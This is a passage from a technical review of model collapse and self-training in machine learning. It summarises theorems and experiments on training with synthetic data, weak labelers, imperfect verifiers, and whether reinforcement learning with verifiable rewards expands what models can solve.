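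They also propose *masking*, which resembles the coin-flipping classifier. The learner occasionally publishes a model that always gives the same outcome, so any other outcome in the next batch must be real.

These methods all depend on knowing what the previous model would have produced. A developer knows this about its own model but usually not about the other models whose output is on the web. Kanabar and Gastpar say that comparable bounds for unknown sources remain an open problem.

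### Learning a whole distribution

A similar threshold appears for generative models, which learn a distribution over texts or images. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, assume that fresh real data make up a share r of every batch and that the learner keeps all batches. They prove that if a learning method's error falls as t^(−p) on real data alone, it falls at least as fast as t^(−min(p, r)) with contamination, apart from a logarithmic factor when p equals r. For estimating an average, p is 1/2, so the error falls more slowly once less than half of each batch is real, which agrees with Amin and colleagues' result.

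The theorem doesn't contradict the example with three loads, because it requires the method to learn every distribution in a convex class, which includes all mixtures of its members. A mixture of labels from two different cuts gives some loads both "held" and "broke" labels, which no single cut can reproduce. ERM over cuts fits the majority label instead of learning the mixture.

The theorem also guarantees convergence only to the distribution that the real data come from. If those data have a constant bias, training converges to the biased distribution at the same rates.

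Barzilai and Shamir consider the harder case in which no real data arrive after the first n samples. Each later model adds n samples of its own, so after T rounds only a share of about 1/T is real. The learner uses *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that give the data the highest probability. Language models train on essentially this objective. Under the paper's conditions, the error of the model after T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

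C √(ln(4d/δ)/n)

where d is the number of parameters and C depends on the family of distributions. T doesn't appear in the bound, although n must grow slowly with it. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises the required n by a factor of less than 16.

The proof extends the calculation for the average. Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the accumulated data, so in round t the model moves by only about 1/t of the batch's random error. The variances of these moves add up to at most a constant multiple of π²/6, however many rounds there are. The error approaches zero only as the size n of the original sample grows, because extra rounds add no information, by the data-processing inequality.

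The conditions are standard in statistics. The probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, the set of possible outcomes must not depend on them, and every change in the parameters must have a detectable effect on the data. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. But the constants depend on the network, so the theorem doesn't determine how large n must be for a language model.

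They also show that keeping the original data isn't enough when smoothness fails. In their first counterexample, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The models can also put a little probability between 2 and 3, some of it in a spike. The spike's position is adjustable, and it becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows.

1. The first model fits almost perfectly, but it puts a probability of about 1/(4n) between 2 and 3.
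2. Among the n samples it generates, at least one falls there about one time in five.
3. The next model can make that stray sample enormously probable by placing a narrow spike on it. Maximum likelihood rewards this so strongly that the model moves a substantial part of its probability away from the truth.

So a model that learns well from real data can fail after one round of training on its own samples, even when all the real data stays in the training set. The model family in this counterexample has to change with n. In a second counterexample, a single family fails for every n, and the number of rounds before it fails can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. Both families are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think failures of this kind are unlikely without such abrupt changes.

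### Models that learn from each other

The web contains the output of many models, and developers also deliberately train models on other models' answers. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* An arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. In every round, each model with incoming arrows discards its old data and trains on new samples from its sources. A *stable source* never changes, such as real data or a model that has stopped training.

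A model has collapsed if the ratio of its error to the error it would have after training on the same number of real samples grows without limit. Whether this happens depends only on which sources and models each model learns from. A group of models will collapse if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models. Every model that learns from that group, directly or indirectly, will also collapse. For all other models, the ratio stays bounded.

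Suppose three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. All four collapse, even if 99% of the fourth model's data are real. The three drift like the estimate whose data were replaced in every round, and the fourth inherits a fixed share of their error. If that share is 1%, the fourth inherits only 1/10,000 (1% squared) of the variance, so thousands of rounds could pass before the drift mattered.

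A small change to the network can make a whole group of models collapse. Suppose a model learns from real data, stops training, and then teaches several others. It keeps them all stable. But if it starts learning from one of its students, and that student has no other teacher, both lose their stable source and the whole group collapses, including any student that also receives real data.

Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, when samples grow, for a broad family of methods that minimise an average loss. Every arrow must supply at least a fixed share of the data its target receives. In the regression theorem, each round's sample must also stay small compared with the number of rounds. The guarantee against collapse also requires that all the models would have similar errors if trained on real data.

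*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for small disturbances to die out in a network of models that train on one another's output, when each model also keeps some real data of its own. For each model i, βᵢ is an upper bound on how strongly retraining amplifies a small change in the generated data it receives, and wᵢⱼ is the share of those data that comes from model j. The products βᵢwᵢⱼ form a matrix. If every eigenvalue of this matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value, models that start close enough to an equilibrium return to it. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and leaves out the random error of finite samples.

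When models estimate an average and give weight 1 to real data and λ to generated data, β is λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1, so the network is stable. But the equilibrium may not match anyone's real data. Suppose one workshop's brackets weigh 100 grams on average and another's weigh 110, and each workshop's model gives equal weight to its own measurements and to the other model's output. The estimates settle at 103.3 and 106.7 grams, so both models stay wrong about their own brackets.

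## How much outside signal is enough

A model that trains on its own output can keep improving if every round adds information about the right answers, and this doesn't require a large set of true labels. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya et al., 2025) proves that a source that is wrong 95% of the time can be enough if there is also a reliable check on the model's own answers.

### Strong learners and weak data

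The procedure works on a fixed set of prompts, such as 7,000 mathematics problems, and uses two outside aids. One is a *quality check*, which correctly determines whether the model's answer is good. The other is a *weak labeler*, a source that correctly answers at least a fraction β of any set of prompts. It could be a person who writes answers or corrects the model's drafts. The labeler doesn't have to identify which of its answers are right, and it may succeed only on the easiest prompts it receives.

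Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes k answers to each prompt. If any of them passes the quality check, the procedure keeps one that does.
2. The prompts without a correct answer go to the weak labeler, which answers each of them once. Nobody checks these answers.
3. Both kinds of answer join the training data from earlier rounds. Each checked answer has weight 1, and the labeler's answers in that round share a total weight of α.
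4. A new model trains on all the data until its answers to each prompt have the same proportions as in the weighted data.

For a target error ε and a set of |P| prompts, the theorem requires

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 rounds

k ≥ (2 ln T + ln |P|)/β samples per prompt in each round

With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the final model then answers a random prompt from the set correctly with probability at least 1 − ε.

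Suppose the labeler answers 5% of any set correctly, ε and α are both 0.1, and there are 7,000 prompts. The formulas give 101 rounds with 362 samples per prompt in each round, or about 256 million samples in total. The labeler writes at most about 140,000 answers, because the number of prompts it receives shrinks by at least 5% each round. At most 7,000 of those answers have to be correct, one for each prompt.

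The first 60 rounds are for finding correct answers. The labeler solves at least 5% of the remaining prompts in each round, so fewer than 5% of the original set remain at the end. One correct answer to a prompt is enough, even after many wrong ones. The labeler's answers share a fixed total weight, so each one weighs more as the number of failed prompts falls. If the newest answer to a prompt has weight 1, the one before it has weight at most 0.95, the one before that at most 0.95², and so on. All the answers to that prompt together weigh at most 20, so the newest has at least 5% of the total. The next model then gives that answer at least 5% of the time, and the chance that none of 362 samples gives it is less than one in 100 million.

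From then on, the quality check adds a correct answer with weight 1 in every round. The labeler's old answers to that prompt weigh at most α/β = 2 in total, so after 40 more rounds, correct answers make up at least 95% of the data for the prompt. The final model is right at least 95% of the time on at least 95% of the prompts, so its overall accuracy is at least 90%.

AdaBoost uses a weak learner with true labels, whereas this procedure uses a strong learner with weak labels. Both concentrate on the examples they fail on. The number of rounds AdaBoost needs grows as 1/γ², where γ is the edge, because correct votes have to outweigh wrong ones. The number this procedure needs grows only as 1/β, because the quality check can identify a single correct answer as soon as the model produces it.

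### What the guarantee depends on

If β = 0, all the labeler's answers may be wrong, and if α = 0, they have no weight in training. In either case, a starting model that gives only wrong answers never receives a correct one, however many samples it draws. Real pretrained models solve some prompts, so a quality check alone may improve them, but the guarantee no longer covers prompts they never solve.

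The labeler must be right on at least 5% of every set of prompts, including the hard ones left over from earlier rounds, which is a much stronger condition than being right on 5% of all prompts. Taken literally, the condition also covers sets of one prompt, so a labeler that meets it could answer all 7,000 prompts correctly if it received them one at a time. For a target error of 10%, the proof uses the condition only until about 350 prompts remain. But if the starting model can't solve any of the prompts, the labeler still has to supply correct answers to 95% of them over the run.

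A perfect quality check that could also judge the labeler's answers would make most of the procedure unnecessary. The labeler could answer all the prompts, then retry the ones the check marked wrong. At β = 0.05, 45 repetitions would produce correct answers to 90% of the prompts, and one model could then train on those answers.

Amin and colleagues give two practical reasons against this shortcut. First, people who have already answered the easy prompts would probably succeed on far fewer of the rest, while an improving model gives them better drafts to correct. Second, an automatic check is easier to build for a model's answers than for human answers, which follow less familiar patterns. Both reasons are plausible, but the theorem includes neither effect and assumes that β stays the same as the prompts get harder.

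The theorem also assumes that the learner fits its data exactly, however little weight an answer has. Oddly, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore reduces the required number of rounds from 101 to 62, even though the labeler's answers then have almost no weight. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the idealised learner and expect a real one to need some minimum α. The theorem does not cover new prompts, which are what PAC learning is about. It would hold for a model that merely memorised an answer to each of the 7,000 prompts.

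### Tests on mathematics and code

Amin and colleagues tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 7,000 GSM8K problems, or 32 to each of 374 MBPP tasks. The table shows accuracy on separate test problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
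|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Own answers without a check, five rounds | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own correct answers, five rounds | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Own correct answers and the labeler's answers to failed problems, five rounds | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Own correct answers and the labeler's answers to random problems, five rounds | 42.0% | 33.4% |

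Theories of model collapse predict the kind of loss seen without a check. On GSM8K, training on the model's own checked answers worked as well as training on human-written solutions. The labeler added another 7.5 points. About two thirds of that gain appeared even when the labeler answered random problems, and focusing on the model's failures added the other 2.6 points. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 2.6-point difference is.

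On MBPP, all the methods that used a check had similar test scores, so concentrating on failures gave no advantage there. It did raise accuracy on the training tasks, the only ones the theorem covers, from 59.9% to 69.0%. Amin and colleagues suggest that 374 training tasks may have been too few for the gains to carry over to new ones.

The simulated labeler was the original Gemma 2 2B with an answer key. On GSM8K, it had 56,000 tries per round to divide among the problems it received. For each problem, it returned all its correct answers, or a random wrong one if it had none. A second version mixed correct and wrong answers in equal numbers, and the GSM8K score was almost as high, at 43.8%.

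The labeler stayed useful as the problems got harder because a fixed number of tries was divided among them. With 7,000 problems, each gets eight tries, and with 2,000, each gets 28. If the model solves a problem on 3% of its tries, it has a 22% chance of finding a correct answer in eight tries and a 57% chance in 28.

The answer key was the only external signal, since no person or stronger model supplied solutions. The full method drew up to twice as many samples per round as the method that only checked the model's answers, so some of its advantage may come from the extra sampling.

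### Verifiers that make mistakes

Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have an exact check. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study imperfect checks in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their theory covers linear regression, whose simplest case is estimating an average.

Suppose the workshop's brackets weigh 100 grams on average, but a small batch of measurements gives an estimate of 97. A model generates weights around that estimate with a standard deviation of 4 grams. An inspector accepts only weights between 96 and 108 grams because he thinks the average is about 102. The average of the accepted weights becomes the next estimate, and the process repeats without new measurements.

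With large batches, the estimate moves from 97 to 99.5, 100.7, 101.3 and 101.6 grams, and then approaches 102. The error falls from 3 grams to 0.5 in the first round, but then grows toward 2. The loop still ends closer to the true value than it started, but it would have ended further away if the first estimate had been 99 grams.

Yi and colleagues prove that such a loop converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Apart from sampling noise, each round reduces the distance to that centre by at least a constant factor. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. Early rounds can help even when the verifier is biased, because filtering removes some of the random error in the original estimate. In the long run, the original measurements have no influence on the estimate, which converges to the truth only if the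 verifier is unbiased.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits and a verifier on up to 60,000, then retrained the generator for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that the verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The best retrained generator scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000 images. When the verifier was trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse. The generator's improvement came from the additional images used to train its verifier.

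A check can also be exact but incomplete. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had a small model write programs that reformat names, dates and other text. The model saw two examples of each transformation. In 64 tries, it found a program that fitted both examples on 79% of the easier tasks, but it found one that also worked on further examples on only 68%. On the 11% that make up the difference, a check limited to the two visible examples would have accepted only wrong programs.

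### Teaching a verifier with reference solutions

Language models often fail to detect their own mistakes. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses reference solutions to train a model to detect them better. Qwen3-8B first receives a problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, and criticises the attempt. The same model then learns to act as a verifier by producing this criticism without the reference, and also receives a reward for correct verdicts. At test time, the verifier has no references, and a generator revises its solution up to 20 times until the verifier accepts it.

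On science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all its initial tries, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% when the untrained model checked the solutions, and 21.0% when the trained verifier did. On hard mathematics problems, the scores the untrained verifier gave rose with each revision, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Wu and Raghunathan then had the verifier criticise the generator's attempts during reinforcement learning. They started with a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems, measured before any criticism, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. When the generator criticised its own attempts instead, accuracy rose to 29.8%, so most of the gain didn't require reference solutions. But both versions rewarded the model for final answers that matched the answer key, so self-criticism helped the model use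 this external signal and did not replace it.

### Demonstrations as a target

In self-play fine-tuning, the external signal is a set of reference answers, which the model learns to prefer to its own. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for what one round does, for a common loss function and a model flexible enough to reach the optimum. If p(y) is the model's current probability of an answer y, and r(y) is that answer's probability under the distribution of reference answers, the new probability is proportional to

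p(y) · (r(y)/p(y))^(1/λ)

A larger λ makes the steps smaller. Suppose a question has two possible answers and λ = 2. The reference answers are right 80% of the time, and the model starts out right 20% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 50%, 67% and 74% over three rounds, then approaches 80%. A model that started at 90% would fall towards 80%.

The reference answers therefore set a ceiling, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, the average benchmark score rose by 2.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, and later gains approached zero. The reference dialogues came from OpenAI's models, not from people. The starting model had already trained on these dialogues, and further ordinary training on them added no more than one point, less than self-play gained from the same data.

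### New ability, or old ability concentrated

An answer key or exact checker can identify which of a model's answers are right, but the model has to produce those answers itself. Training with one may therefore only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers have studied this mainly for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that the question is still debated.

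Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started much of the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k to compare published RLVR models with their base models. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. At 128 samples, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead on the Minerva benchmark.

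Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved, but in fewer than 5% of its tries. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes correct answers more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve, while training on a stronger model's solutions can widen it.

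An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 10% to 60% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to zero on the other. With one sample per problem, average accuracy rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 samples per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard RLVR has trouble teaching models to solve new problems. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, all the answers in a batch of eight are wrong 99% of the time.

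A model may still build new solutions from parts it has practised elsewhere. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes this possible by improving the individual steps that longer solutions require. Suppose a solution has 30 steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It succeeds about once in 4.5 million tries. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it succeeds about once in 24. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the original model is allowed.

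The main contrary result comes from ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, which trains for thousands of steps on varied tasks. As Strozzi summarises it, ProRL raised pass@k at every number of samples. It also solved some problems that the base model never solved, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training.

Strozzi's own study had the opposite result. The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B already trained to write text-reformatting programs. It trained for two rounds on programs that it had written and an exact checker had confirmed.

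| Tasks | Samples per task | Solved before | Solved after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The starting model was ahead at 64 samples in all four training runs. The average gain at eight samples also shrank between the first round and the second, from 7.2 to 1.9 points on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. This is a small study of one model, and two rounds are very different from thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Still, the study gives a reason for caution about problems that a base model "never" solves, because some types of task with no successes among three to five examples had success rates of 5% to 38% when Strozzi measured them with more examples.

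### A statistical test of the crossover

Much of the evidence for crossovers is weaker than it looks in the plots. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test compares both models on the same problems and requires clear evidence that one leads at small k and trails at large k. Of nine public RLVR models evaluated with their usual length limits, only one narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had relied on four of the nine.

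A single comparison is even weaker evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RLVR "does not expand" a model's abilities, after pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% for one 14-billion-parameter model. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem.

Length limits can also create or hide a crossover. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the limit made the base model look worse than it was. On the same 1,000 problems, the two curves did not cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support.

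Yang therefore ran a new comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 samples per problem. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL's, fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 samples. Two models with seven billion parameters showed no clear loss. The ProRL result is evidence against the claim that ProRL's model outperforms its base model at every number of samples, at least on competition problems. It doesn't rule out that ProRL's model solves some problems its base model can't, such as the larger graph-colouring puzzles.

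The losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 tries, while ProRL's model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Training raised the success rate on most hard problems, often several-fold, but 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve became practically unsolvable. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common one. It usually still failed when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution.

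In four more reinforcement learning runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trained versions fell behind at about 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout, so training doesn't always have this effect.

Spending more search on the problems a model fails may limit the loss. On the MBPP training tasks, Gemma's pass@32 was 69.8% before training and 69.0% after five rounds on its own correct answers. With the simulated labeler concentrating on failures, it rose to 84.0%. The original model generated all of the labeler's correct programs, with more tries at each task as the number of failures fell. Training made these rare solutions common enough to appear within 32 tries. However, the model had trained on these tasks, and its score on new ones hardly changed.
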